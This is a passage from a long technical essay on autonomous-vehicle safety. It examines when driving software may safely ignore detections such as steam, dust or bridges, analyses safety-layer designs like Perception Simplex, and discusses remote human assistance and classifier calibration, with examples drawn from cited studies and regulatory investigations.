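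Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions, but three systems may propose three different paths. In Mobileye's example, one suggests turning left, another turning right and the third going straight on. Mobileye's solution is a scheme called primary-guardian-fallback. The primary system proposes an answer, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the car uses the fallback's answer if the guardian rejects it.

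In its investor slides, Mobileye states that if the primary, guardian, and fallback each fail with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of order ε². A bad answer gets through if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, if the guardian wrongly rejects a good answer and the fallback is wrong, or if both the primary and the fallback are wrong. Each case needs two failures, so the total probability of error is at most 3ε².

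Suppose the primary system mistakes a person for steam and removes her from its object list. The car still avoids her if the guardian rejects the path through her and the fallback treats the cluster as solid. But if the guardian checks the path against the same filtered object list, it will approve the path. Separate camera and lidar–radar subsystems, which Mobileye describes on its public safety page, reduce this risk. Mobileye claims that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's chance of missing it. The company bases this claim on its design, and it holds only to the extent that the two subsystems fail independently.

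Separate perception also has drawbacks. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares safety architectures, notes that a design with one separate safety model of the surroundings is sensitive to that model's false alarms. Combining the free space found by the main and safety systems reduces the interruptions these alarms cause, but makes ordinary driving more conservative. It also creates a risk that developers build the two systems in ways that depend on each other.

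### Harmless places and irrelevant objects

Tesla's 2016 post also proposed discounting radar detections by location. On radar, an overhead sign or a bridge beyond a dip in the road can look like an object in the car's path, and Tesla considered satellite positioning and map data too imprecise to determine whether the car would pass underneath. Its cars would therefore record where they detected stationary objects and compare when they would have braked with what their drivers did. Once several cars had driven safely past an object, the software would add it to a geocoded whitelist, and radar detections at that location could be ignored.

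Safe passes are good evidence that a bridge is harmless, but they provide no information about a lorry that breaks down beneath it the following week. The whitelist would hide the lorry only if the software mistook its radar return for the bridge's and the camera also missed it. A designer could reduce this risk by storing the bridge's usual radar signature as well as its position, and cancelling the exemption if the signature changes.

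Tesla planned to increase the braking force gradually, reaching full strength when the car was about 99.99% certain of a collision. In the earlier two-action example, the car needed about the same certainty that the way was *clear* before it could drive on. Tesla's car would also brake less hard at lower confidence, its camera could also detect the obstacle, and a driver was supervising.If full braking had been the only decision, the threshold would imply that a needless full stop was roughly 10,000 times as bad as a collision. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla would begin radar braking only when the data showed that false braking would be rare. Neither account sets a comparable limit on missed obstacles.

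A planner may also ignore an object on grounds of reachability, meaning that the object cannot reach the car in time to matter. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (Topan, Chen et al., 2023), an NVIDIA-led paper, describes how to calculate a zone around the car within which an obstacle could be dangerous, given how both might move. A zone that allows for anything the car might do is larger than necessary, so the method calculates a smaller one for each manoeuvre. In numerical experiments the zones shrank by up to 76% and still included every obstacle that mattered under the model's assumptions.

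A pedestrian outside the zone is safe to ignore only if the car keeps to that manoeuvre and the pedestrian moves no faster than the model assumes. The software has to recalculate the zone before the car swerves. The method also needs the pedestrian's true position, so it cannot correct the error if a detector places her too far away.

A learned estimate of relevance gives a weaker guarantee. In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested whether a planner does better when software removes objects that seem unimportant. They ran six pre-trained detectors on 10 of the 150 validation scenes in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with 40 labelled moments per scene. They scored each detected object from 0 to 1 by its distance, whether its path would cross the car's, and the time until a collision, then removed objects that scored below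 a threshold.

They measured the difference between the path the planner chose with the detector's objects and the path it chose with the correct ones. Filtering substantially improved the average path for the three detectors with the worst initial scores. It made little difference for two of the others and slightly worsened the average for the sixth when the test included all kinds of object. The single worst path also got worse in some cases. Ceccarelli and Montecchi suggest this happened because the filter removed too much in difficult scenes.

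A second rule combined relevance with the detector's confidence. In one illustrative setting, the planner received an unimportant object only if the detector's confidence was above 0.845, but received an important one if it was above 0.5. The car could therefore react to something close on less evidence, which is sensible. The average error for one lidar detector fell from 78.3 to 40.1, but for the best detector only from 3.49 to 3.25. Across all the detectors and measures, 28 of 36 results were better than with the simpler filter.

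These results are weak evidence for letting a classifier remove obstacles on the road. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same ten scenes they reported results for, and the filters had more settings to adjust than the baseline, so some of the gain may not carry over to other scenes. They also acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a safe deviation from a hazardous one. A filter could improve the average by making 399 paths slightly smoother, even if it sent the 400th into a pedestrian.

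### Lowering the cost of a collision

When a planner lowers the collision penalty for an object it considers harmless, as Waymo's may have done with the utility pole, its plan can depend heavily on whether it uses only the most likely class or weighs each class by its probability. Suppose the penalty is 1 for hitting a plastic bag, 10,000 for hitting something solid and 2 for going round, and a classifier is 99% sure that an object is a bag. A planner that uses only the most likely class will drive through the object, because it calculates a penalty of 1 for doing so. A planner that also counts the 1% chance that the object is solid calculates an average penalty of about 101 for hitting it, so it goes round.

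In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) passed this uncertainty on to the planner instead of deleting doubtful objects. Their planner was a neural network that learned to imitate an expert driver. Its input was a grid showing the scene from above, in which objects appeared more strongly the higher the detector's confidence in them. They trained it on 175,000 frames from one town in the CARLA driving simulator, adding ghosts (false detections) near the car with a probability of 10%, and tested it in another town.

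The comparison planner had learned from perfect data and did not account for uncertainty. The researchers ran it with perfect perception, with ghosts shown at full strength, and with a threshold that deleted low-confidence objects.

| Treatment of doubtful detections | Average speed (m/s) | Average jerk | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect perception, no ghosts | 4.2 | 20.5 | 0% |
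| Keep every detection at full strength | 3.2 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Delete those below a threshold | 4.0 | 20.6 | 5% |
| Delete, with the confidence scores shifted | 3.9 | 21.0 | 5% |
| Pass the confidence to the planner | 4.2 | 20.4 | 5% |

Keeping every detection reduced the average speed by about a quarter and made the ride rougher. Passing on the confidence scores restored the speed, even when the researchers also shifted those scores. Only the two set-ups that kept every detection at full strength, one of which had no ghosts, avoided collisions, but Bühler and colleagues warn that this difference has little statistical significance. The reported success rates come in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests about 40 runs for each set-up. If so, a 5% collision rate means two collisions, and a set-up with none could still have a true collision rate as high as 7%.

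The two planners differed in their training as well as their input, so part of the improvement may come from exposure to ghosts during training. The ghosts also typically lasted only two or three frames, whereas steam can fill a lane for minutes. Most importantly, the method assumes that real objects usually get higher confidence scores than false ones. A person partly hidden by steam may get a low score, and the planner's training would then lead it to drive towards her.

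The researchers also tested a simulated lidar with a learned detector instead of artificial ghosts. With 32 laser beams, collisions occurred in 10% of runs when detections below a confidence of 0.5 were deleted, and in 5% when the planner received the confidence. With 64 beams, the rate was 5% for both methods. This is some evidence that passing uncertainty to the planner helps most when detection is poor, although the detector's average precision for pedestrians within 50 metres was below 50% with either lidar.

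Fixed rules can also limit a learned planner by checking its decisions. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a rule-based layer that could replace an unsafe decision. They report 95% fewer collisions than with the learned planner alone, and they also used the system to drive a car in central San Francisco. NVIDIA's designs of 2025 and 2026 likewise pair a learned driving model with a classical software stack. Such a pairing can correct a planner that gives too little weight to a known obstacle, but it cannot correct a removal if both halves receive the same object list after the obstacle has been deleted from it.

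### Deleting dust on work sites

Mines and construction sites have a version of the steam problem all day long. Halder (2021), in *Automated Object Detection In A Dusty Environment*, a patent application for SafeAI, a company that automates heavy machinery, proposes running a dust classifier alongside an ordinary object classifier. The software keeps a library of dust classifiers, each trained for a particular setting, such as a gold mine in Western Australia or a machine moving in reverse. It compares the two classifiers' answers as follows:

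| Dust classifier | Object classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | No object | Only dust |
| Dust | Stationary object, low confidence | Only dust |
| Dust | Moving object, or stationary object with high confidence | Keep the object |
| Not dust | Any answer | Use the object classifier's answer |
| Ambiguous | Stationary object, low confidence | Stop in a fail-safe mode |
| Ambiguous | Any other answer | Use the object classifier's answer |

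The rule deletes a detected object only in the second row. Halder describes trusting the object classifier in the third row as the safer assumption. The rule is considerably more careful than deleting everything that looks like dust, but a worker standing still in a dust cloud could match the second row without either classifier making an unusual mistake. Dust really is present, and it makes the worker harder to recognise, which lowers the object classifier's confidence.

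Together, the two answers are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear. A safer rule would also require a measurement through the cloud, such as lidar returns from the ground behind it, before deleting anything. Another risk is choosing the wrong classifier from the library. If an operator moves a machine to a different mine without changing the setting, the dust is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in that classifier's training data.

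Halder also suggests milder responses to dust, such as slowing down, switching to other sensors and sounding a warning. A site could begin with these and record how often the rule in the second row would have deleted something solid. The patent application is evidence of how the company might design such a rule, but it doesn't show how well the rule works.

### Dropping a sensor

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car in which several AI models interpret the surroundings and a voter compares their outputs. If one model deviates significantly from the others, the voter excludes it before the software combines the results. This protects the car from a faulty model, but the excluded model may be the only one that has detected a real obstacle. Its other detections are also lost, including any that are consistent with the other models' outputs. The design therefore adds a separate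 fallback path that does not use AI. If only the excluded model detected a pedestrian, this path can prevent a collision only if it takes over even when the remaining models agree.

Tesla made a permanent choice of this kind when it removed radar from its cars. Tesla says Model 3 and Model Y cars for Europe and the Middle East now rely on cameras and neural networks. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued in December 2021 that radar has trouble with small pedestrians whom the cameras easily detect, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Tesla 'Phantom Braking' Complaints*. Removing a low-detail sensor avoids having to decide which sensor to believe, but the car also loses a sensor that could detect metal objects through fog.

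The change did not end phantom braking. Citing a Washington Post analysis, The Drive reported that NHTSA received no more than five complaints about it a month from April to September 2021, then 13 in October, 51 in November, 32 in December and 24 in January. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) linked the broader rise to the move to cameras. The Drive considered a software update released in late October a more likely cause, because complaints rose months after Tesla changed the hardware. News coverage then prompted hundreds more complaints in February 2022, so the totals partly reflect publicity.

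Poor visibility is a more direct test of a camera-only design. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises an investigation of an estimated 2.41 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving software. The alleged defect was that the software failed to detect when poor visibility had degraded its performance, and so failed to warn the driver appropriately. A system that drops a sensor needs to detect when the remaining sensors are no longer sufficient.

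### The case for removing more

Advocates of removal argue that braking can injure people too. Tesla wrote in its 2016 post that frequent unnecessary braking could at worst cause injury. According to InsideEVs, when the company recalled about 12,000 cars over a similar fault in October 2021, it said it knew of no collisions but that phantom braking could increase the risk of a rear-end crash. In their formal model, the Mobileye researchers likewise count some false detections, which they call ghosts, as safety-critical mistakes.

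Mobileye also argues that a car can be too cautious even without braking hard. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest car would drive slowly enough to stop for a child who rode out on an electric bike, but it would block the street, and no human drives like that. The company concludes that regulators should define a reasonable risk, as they already do in part when they set speed limits. Mobileye sells these systems and benefits from a looser standard, but its description of the trade-off is fair.

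The argument is strongest on fast roads. If one needless stop in 1,000 caused a crash as harmful as hitting a solid object, the average harm of a needless stop would rise from 1 to 11 on the scale used earlier. The car could then drive on if the chance of something solid were below about 11 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. Where 2% of clusters are solid, the steam classifier would easily pass the two-action test, and a car that always stopped would do more harm than it prevented.

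The best public record suggests that the true figure was much lower for Tesla's phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 cars. It lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,900 reports in total, with no crashes or injuries. If those reports were a random sample of needless braking, we could be 95% confident that fewer than one event in about 8,600 would cause a crash. At that rate, crashes would at most roughly double the cost of a needless stop in the example. The sample is not random, but drivers have more reason to report a crash than a jolt. However, the Philadelphia Inquirer had found at least one report of an injury among the early complaints.

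Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says NHTSA found a low demonstrated safety risk. After software updates, reports of phantom braking fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. These cars had drivers who could press the accelerator. A driverless car that stops and stays in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it much more, so Tesla's record does not refute the advocates' case for robotaxis.

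### Asking a person

A machine can also stop and let a person decide. Halder notes that autonomous machines on work sites may wait for a human supervisor when they cannot interpret their sensor data with confidence, and some driverless farm machines also stop and request a person's decision. The machine treats the object as solid until the person responds. It can then hit something only if the person misses the object in the images or the object arrives after the person has looked.

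Waiting for a person to answer suits a tractor, because a few minutes' wait in an empty field endangers nobody. A robotaxi in traffic needs an answer quickly, and a large fleet may need many answers. If 1,000 cars each sent two queries an hour and each query took 30 seconds to answer, about 17 people would have to work without a pause. In cold weather, many cars might send queries about steam at the same time, when the queue was already longest.

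A person may also do no better than the classifier. If both see only the camera image, a plume that hides a pedestrian from the classifier probably hides her from the person too. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless plumes may stop looking carefully. A designer can measure how often the person misses obstacles by occasionally inserting recorded images with a known obstacle among the real questions. If 2% of the clusters are solid, a person who wrongly clears more than about one solid object in 200 would fail the two-action test applied to the classifier.

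The advantage of stopping first is that the car can move off slowly. At 5 kilometres per hour it can stop in less than a metre, so it can keep checking as it approaches the cloud. The person's permission should therefore include a speed limit, apply only to the object in the images, and expire after a few seconds or as soon as a sensor detects something new.

A remote person's permission should not be enough to override what the car has detected. In 2026 the NTSB took up a case involving a remote answer about a school bus. If a car has correctly stopped for a bus and asks a remote person whether the bus's signals are active, a mistaken "no" can send the car past children who are crossing. The car could instead move only when both the person and its own perception find the signals inactive. If they disagree, it should stay where it is and ask a second person.

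NHTSA opened its recall query into Waymo's school-bus remedy on November 6, 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record, an online register of robot incidents that relied on press reports for this entry. An earlier NHTSA investigation had documented cars passing stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. For each incident in the new query, investigators need to establish whether the software or a remote worker decided that the car could go, because correcting the prediction software would not prevent a remote worker from giving a wrong answer.

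## Default-deny and override compared under the same fault

A safety layer can detect an obstacle without learned software, but it may need learned software to tell whether the obstacle is in the car's lane. Designers usually keep learned output out of the safety layer because they cannot verify it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, Bansal and colleagues work out when a safety layer could use such output without losing its guarantee. They compare how their design and a default-deny design respond when the main software misses the same obstacle.

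The new design adds two links to Perception Simplex. The first lets the safety layer send the main software the reason it rejected a planned action, such as the position of an obstacle that the plan ignored. The main software can then propose another action. The car carries out that action if it passes the same check; otherwise, the safety layer brakes. The check uses no learned output, so this link preserves the guarantee as long as the check never approves an unsafe action and the car always has a safe one available.

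The second link sends learned lane positions to the safety layer, which brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther to the side. This is an override policy because a learned lane position can prevent the car from braking for something its lidar has detected, so a wrong position could cause a false removal.

### Independent, upstream and downstream functions

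Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a graph to decide which outputs the safety layer may use. Each node is a function, such as detecting lanes. An arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first, so a fault in the first causes a fault in the second with some probability. The arrows never form a loop, and every chain of arrows ends at the same function, such as the planner.

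In a simple version of this graph, a preprocessing stage feeds the main obstacle detector. The detector feeds a module that refines the obstacles, and both feed the planner. The lane detector has its own arrow to the planner, and so does the safety layer's obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues classify each learned function by its position relative to the main obstacle detector:

| Position | Definition | Example | Can the safety layer use its output? |
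|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No chain of arrows links it to the main obstacle detector in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream | A chain of arrows leads from it to the main obstacle detector | Preprocessing of sensor data | No |
| Downstream | A chain of arrows leads from the main obstacle detector to it | Refinement of detected obstacles | The proof does not cover this case |

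Perception Simplex guarantees that the car still stops if the main detector misses an obstacle and nothing else is wrong. Using an independent output, such as lane positions, keeps this guarantee. If the missed obstacle is the only fault, the lane positions are correct, so the safety layer places the obstacle in the correct lane and brakes when it should. If the lane positions are wrong but the main detector works, the risk is unchanged because the main software has detected the obstacle. Using lane positions in the safety layer can therefore do harm only when both the lane positions and the main detector are faulty.

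Using an upstream output breaks the guarantee because a learned filter's mistake can then reach both layers, which is the common-cause failure described earlier. Suppose the filter has erased an obstacle from the lidar data and the main detector has missed it. If the filter's fault has a 30% chance of making the safety layer miss the obstacle too, and a missed obstacle leads to an unsafe plan 90% of the time, the car fails in 27% of these cases. If the safety layer reads the unfiltered data, the failure rate in this model is zero.

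Sending a downstream output back to the safety layer would add a backward arrow, which the model does not allow. Analysing this would require following faults from one processing cycle to the next, which Bansal and colleagues leave to future work. They therefore exclude downstream outputs without having proved that using them is unsafe.

### When both functions fail

Neither safety design has a guarantee when the lane detector and the main obstacle detector fail together, but the model still allows a comparison. It needs three probabilities:

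- f1 is the chance that wrong lane positions make the planner choose an unsafe action.
- f2 is the chance that a missed obstacle makes the planner choose an unsafe action if no safety layer intervenes.
- f3 is the chance that wrong lane positions make the safety layer fail to respond to the obstacle.

With default-deny, the safety layer handles the missed obstacle, and only the first danger remains. When the safety layer uses lane positions, the car also fails if the missed obstacle leads to an unsafe plan and the lane error stops the safety layer from responding. The chance of both is f2f3, and the formula subtracts f1f2f3 to avoid counting the overlap twice. For example, let f1 be 0.1, f2 be 0.9 and f3 be 0.3.

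| Design | Chance of failure when both functions are faulty | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny | f1 | 10% |
| Safety layer that uses lane positions | f1 + f2f3 − f1f2f3 | 34.3% |
| Learned driver alone | f1 + f2 − f1f2 | 91% |

The order of the three designs never changes, although they can tie. Using lane positions adds a risk of f2f3(1 − f1), which in this example more than triples the chance of failure. Bansal and colleagues describe this extra risk as marginal, but whether it is depends on the values of f1, f2 and f3.

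Bansal and colleagues defend the link by comparing lane detection to brakes. Perception Simplex already assumes that the brakes work, and a car with wrong lane positions could drift into oncoming traffic whatever its safety layer does. This is a fair point about long-lasting errors, but a lane error that lasts half a second may barely change the car's course, yet could stop the safety layer from braking just when braking would have prevented a collision. For brief errors, f1 may be small while f3 is large, and the comparison with brakes is then much weaker.

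### What happened in the simulations

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator. The main software was TransFuser++, a learned driver that turns camera and lidar data into steering, throttle and brake commands. A stationary obstacle stood either in the car's lane or in the next lane, near the car's lane. There was no other traffic, and the weather was clear. Each of the three designs drove each scenario ten times, for 60 runs in total.

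To simulate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present, so all three designs faced the same fault. A run ended once emergency braking stopped the car.

| Design | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the lane: routes completed | Obstacle beside the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed | Average time of completed routes |
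|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.5 s |
| Default-deny | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15.3 s |
| Safety layer that uses lane positions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the lane, the car stopped every time under both safety designs. It never completed the route because a full stop ended the run. When the obstacle was beside the lane, the default-deny car usually stopped, although it could have passed. The car that used lane positions usually slowed and drove on, but it stopped in three runs because the lane detector placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane.

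The difference between one completed route and seven is probably not due to chance. If the ten runs were independent and the two designs were equally likely to finish, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The collision results are much weaker evidence, because even if the runs were independent, a design with no collisions in ten could still have a true collision rate of up to 26%. The runs also repeated the same simple scenes, so they provide little information about other situations.

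The default-deny car in this comparison was also stricter than necessary, because it treated its whole field of view as its own lane. The original Perception Simplex of Bansal and colleagues brakes only for obstacles that could overlap the planned path, so some of the gain from using lane positions may come from the unusually cautious baseline.

A check against the planned path might have let the car pass without using lane positions. The planned path also comes from learned software, but the car will follow it, so the safety layer only needs to check that the path is clear, without relying on the software's judgement that it is safe. A fairer comparison would include a default-deny car with this check.

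The learned driver was almost five seconds faster than either safety design, but that difference isn't only the time lost by slowing for the obstacle. In the example run that Bansal and colleagues plot, the learned driver also drove too fast for the safety layer to guarantee a stop.

### Sending the obstacle back to the planner

TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints from a safety layer, so the researchers tested the first link separately in nuPlan, a simulator with a planner that can. The main software again missed an obstacle in the car's lane, but this time the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to the planner. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%). It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the point where the safety layer would brake.

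Bansal and colleagues don't report how often the same planner finished without the link, or how the other ten runs ended. The result therefore shows that a car can sometimes drive round an obstacle its main software missed, but not how much the link helped. The 74% can't be compared with the 70% from CARLA, because the simulator, planner and scenario were all different.

This link is still the less risky of the two for a designer worried about needless stops. On the cold street, the safety layer could report to the planner that the lane is blocked 30 metres ahead. If the next lane were free, the car could pass the cluster without determining whether it was steam.

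The link remains safe only if repeated attempts cannot get an unsafe action past the check. In the draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when software keeps proposing actions until a check accepts one. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, ten unsafe proposals have a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and 50 have a 92% chance. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a check that never accepts an unsafe action, but a designer who replaced that check with a learned classifier would face the problem. A planner that tried ten slightly different paths through a cloud would give the classifier ten chances to wrongly accept one.

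### One network behind both outputs

The main weakness in the case for using lane positions is its definition of independence. Two functions count as independent if neither feeds the other, even if a third feeds both. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that lane and obstacle detection may use the same sensor data, but they treat the two as separate branches and state that this independence holds in TransFuser++.

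In TransFuser++, the two outputs share an encoder, the part of a network that turns raw sensor data into features, which are the internal patterns the network uses to produce its outputs. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), which introduced TransFuser++, this encoder learns to support both object boxes and a labelled map of the scene. Lane markings and vehicles are two classes in that map. If the encoder produces poor features for part of the road, the network may both miss a vehicle there and misplace the lane boundary.

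When the encoder is drawn as a separate node, it has one arrow to the obstacle detector and another to the lane detector. The encoder is therefore upstream, so the safety layer may not use its output directly. But the safety layer may use the lane positions, which depend on the encoder. A single fault in the encoder can then reach both layers, which excluding upstream functions was meant to prevent.

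The theorem still holds, because it covers only cases in which the lane positions are correct, and in those cases the car stops. The shared encoder affects how often the lane positions are wrong when the detector has missed something, and the model does not estimate that rate.

Suppose the obstacle detector and the lane detector each fail in one situation in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one situation in a million. With the earlier values of f1, f2 and f3, using lane positions then adds about one failure in four million situations. If the lane detector instead fails in a tenth of the situations in which the obstacle detector fails, both fail in one situation in 10,000. The added risk is then 100 times as high, or about one failure in 41,000 situations.

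The simulations could not reveal shared failures, because the researchers introduced the fault by replaying driving commands, which left the encoder undisturbed, and assumed that the lane positions were correct. To test for such failures, they would need to disturb the sensor data or the encoder, then measure how often both outputs went wrong. Steam would be a good test, because a plume that hides a person may also hide nearby lane markings.

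Other driving networks share features in the same way. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, describes several systems that save computation by using a single shared network to detect objects, drivable areas and lanes. *Real-time Joint Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation Network for Automated Driving* (2019) lists the loss of complete independence between the algorithms as a drawback of sharing, because it makes the network harder to design and debug. The loss matters more when a safety argument relies on that independence.

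A designer could reduce the risk by using a separate network for lanes, preferably with different sensors and training data. The safety layer could also use lane positions only to choose between hard and gentle braking, as long as gentle braking would still stop the car in time. A lane error would then be less likely to cause a collision, which lowers f3 in the model.

### Obstacles that move

As in Perception Simplex, the guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. Bansal and colleagues note that this limit matters less on motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. It matters more once the safety layer discounts obstacles by lane, because a pedestrian in the next lane, unlike a parked van, may be in front of the car a second later.

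In the Tempe crash, a safety layer that used the woman's current lane would have responded weakly, or not at all, until she entered the car's lane. The stricter default-deny car would have started to brake as soon as its lidar detector found her, which might have been early enough to stop. Neither design guarantees a stop in time, but the stricter one would probably have done better.

A vehicle cannot brake for everyone on the pavement, so a practical design still needs a way to discount people who are not about to enter the road. The evidence from stationary obstacles doesn't show how to do that safely.

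### What this means for a steam classifier

The proof does not cover the usual form of removal by class, because Bansal and colleagues exclude functions downstream of the main obstacle detector, such as a steam classifier that receives its detections. Their fault model also suggests why using the classifier's output would be risky. Suppose the main detector places a box around only the upper part of a plume and misses the person standing in it. The box contains only vapour, so the detector's fault causes the classifier to fail too. If the safety layer accepts the "steam" label, the original fault has disabled both layers.

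A designer could try to avoid this by running the classifier directly on the camera image, in a separate network that exchanges no data with the main detector. The classifier would then count as independent, and the theorem would apply. But the theorem would guarantee a stop only when the classifier was right, and the designer would still need to establish whether it was.

Unlike working brakes and roughly correct lane positions, a steam classifier is not essential to safe driving, because a car that treats every plume as solid can still stop. Adding the classifier to the safety layer therefore makes safety depend on something it did not depend on before.

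Wan and colleagues treat unverified output as harmless if it can only reduce the set of actions that the safety layer permits. This test is more useful than a function's position in the graph. A classifier that makes the car stop for a doubtful object passes. Their example of a harmful rule skips the check when the main software reports high confidence, and a rule that ignores a lidar cluster because the classifier is 99% sure it is steam works in much the same way. The lane link also fails, because it lets the car pass obstacles for which a default-deny car would brake. An output that fails the test can still be useful, but the safety case must then account for its errors.

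Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no classifier can escape. Suppose the car may face either an empty plume or a plume with a person in it. Let α be the chance that a rule lets the car drive on when the person is there, and β the chance that it stops the car when the plume is empty. Let δ measure how different the sensor data are in the two situations, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if the data always reveal which it is. Then

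α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.1, a rule that stops for only 5% of empty plumes will let the car drive on at least 85% of the time when someone is inside. To meet the earlier limit of about one solid object in 3,900, the rule would have to stop for almost 90% of empty plumes. More training cannot change this tradeoff, because it comes from the sensor data and applies to any rule that uses that data.

The designer can raise δ by adding a sensor or slowing the car so that it collects more data. Stopping short of the plume avoids the limit altogether, because it is safe in both situations.

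## Testing whether the classifier's confidence can be trusted

A designer who wants the car to drive through plumes instead of stopping short of them has to decide how high the classifier's score for "steam" must be. The designer can take a score of 99.9% to mean that one such label in 1,000 is wrong only after comparing the classifier's scores with what was really there.

### Why a score is not yet a probability

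A neural network calculates a raw number for each class, and a standard formula converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The scores look like probabilities, but the formula would produce such scores from any raw numbers.

Suppose a classifier chooses between "steam" and "solid", and its raw number for steam is 3.5 higher than for solid. The formula gives steam a score of 97.1%. Doubling every raw number would raise that score to 99.9%, but the classifier would still choose the same label for every cluster, so an accuracy test can't show which score is right.

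Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, 99% of the cases that it scores at 99% are right. The usual summary of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use a version for object detectors. They sort the detections into bins by score and calculate

error = Σ w_b × |s_b − π_b|,

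where w_b is the share of all detections that fall in bin b, s_b is their average score and π_b is the share of them that are correct. The table applies the same formula to 10,000 clusters that an imaginary classifier has labelled as steam.

| Score | Clusters | Average score | Really steam | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–90% | 1,000 | 70% | 68% | 0.20% |
| 90–99% | 3,000 | 95% | 94% | 0.30% |
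| 99–100% | 6,000 | 99.995% | 99.8% | 0.12% |

The total error is only about 0.6%, but the scores in the top bin imply that 0.3 of its 6,000 clusters are something other than steam, when 12 actually are. If those 12 are solid, the true risk is 20 in 10,000, 40 times what the scores imply. With the costs used earlier, a car that must either drive on or stop would wrongly drive on if it relied on the scores.

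The average doesn't show this because it measures gaps in percentage points. The gap between 99.995% and 99.8% is tiny on that scale, but removal depends on the remaining fraction of a percent. Wide bins add to the problem. Beemelmanns and colleagues use 25 bins, so if the bins are equally wide, the top one groups scores of 96% with scores of 99.99%.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. If 98% of clusters are steam, a program that gives every cluster a 98% chance of being steam is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell a person from steam.

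### High scores for unfamiliar objects

A classifier can pass every ordinary test and still give extreme scores to things it has never encountered. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (2016), Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries. All seven sorted 400 new images without a mistake. The researchers then tested them on five kinds of sign that were absent from the training data, such as "keep left" and "roadworks ahead". Neither answer could be right for these signs, so the ideal score was close to 50%.

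The uncertainty scale runs from 0, for a score of 100%, to 1, for an even split. LogitBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, averaged between 0.008 and 0.059 on the five unfamiliar signs, equivalent to scores of roughly 99.9% down to 99.3%. Three classifiers based on Gaussian processes averaged between 0.54 and 0.93, equivalent to scores of roughly 88% down to 65%.

Grimmett and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods draw a boundary between the classes. LogitBoost uses a single boundary, so an unfamiliar sign can get an extreme score just because it falls far to one side. A Gaussian process averages over many boundaries that fit the training data. These boundaries give different classifications for inputs far from that data, so averaging moves the score towards the middle.

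The paper originally concluded that the more cautious classifiers also made better decisions, but the researchers later published a correction. A software setting had stopped one type of classifier, the support vector machine, from giving scores between almost zero and 0.25%. It had pushed some of those scores to almost zero, which made some mistakes look more confident than they should have. After the researchers fixed the setting, the differences between the classifiers no longer had a clear effect on decisions. None of the seven classifiers consistently avoided catastrophic decisions on all three sets of test images (traffic lights, pedestrians and cars). The random forest avoided them only by being uncertain about everything.

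The fault matters to anyone setting a removal threshold because it affected only the most confident scores, the ones removal depends on. Precision and recall at the usual 50% threshold would not have revealed it.

### Calibration in bad weather and new places

Engineers can correct scores after training without changing the network. One common method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the frequency observed for similar scores and never reverses the order of two scores.

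Beemelmanns and colleagues tested this and other corrections on two 3D object detectors, one using cameras and one using lidar. They fitted the corrections on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and measured the error on the other 60%. To test the corrections in unfamiliar conditions, they also used a version of the data with ten kinds of simulated sensor corruption, each at three levels of severity.

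| Scores | Camera, normal data | Camera, corrupted data | Lidar, normal data | Lidar, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Isotonic regression with a familiarity measure | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Ordinary isotonic regression removed most of the lidar detector's error on normal data, but the remaining error nearly quadrupled when the data were corrupted. The last row shows the researchers' method, which also measures how closely an object's internal features resemble those of objects that the detector found correctly during training. It helped only slightly with corrupted data, but more when they trained and corrected the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. There, the error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for ordinary isotonic regression.

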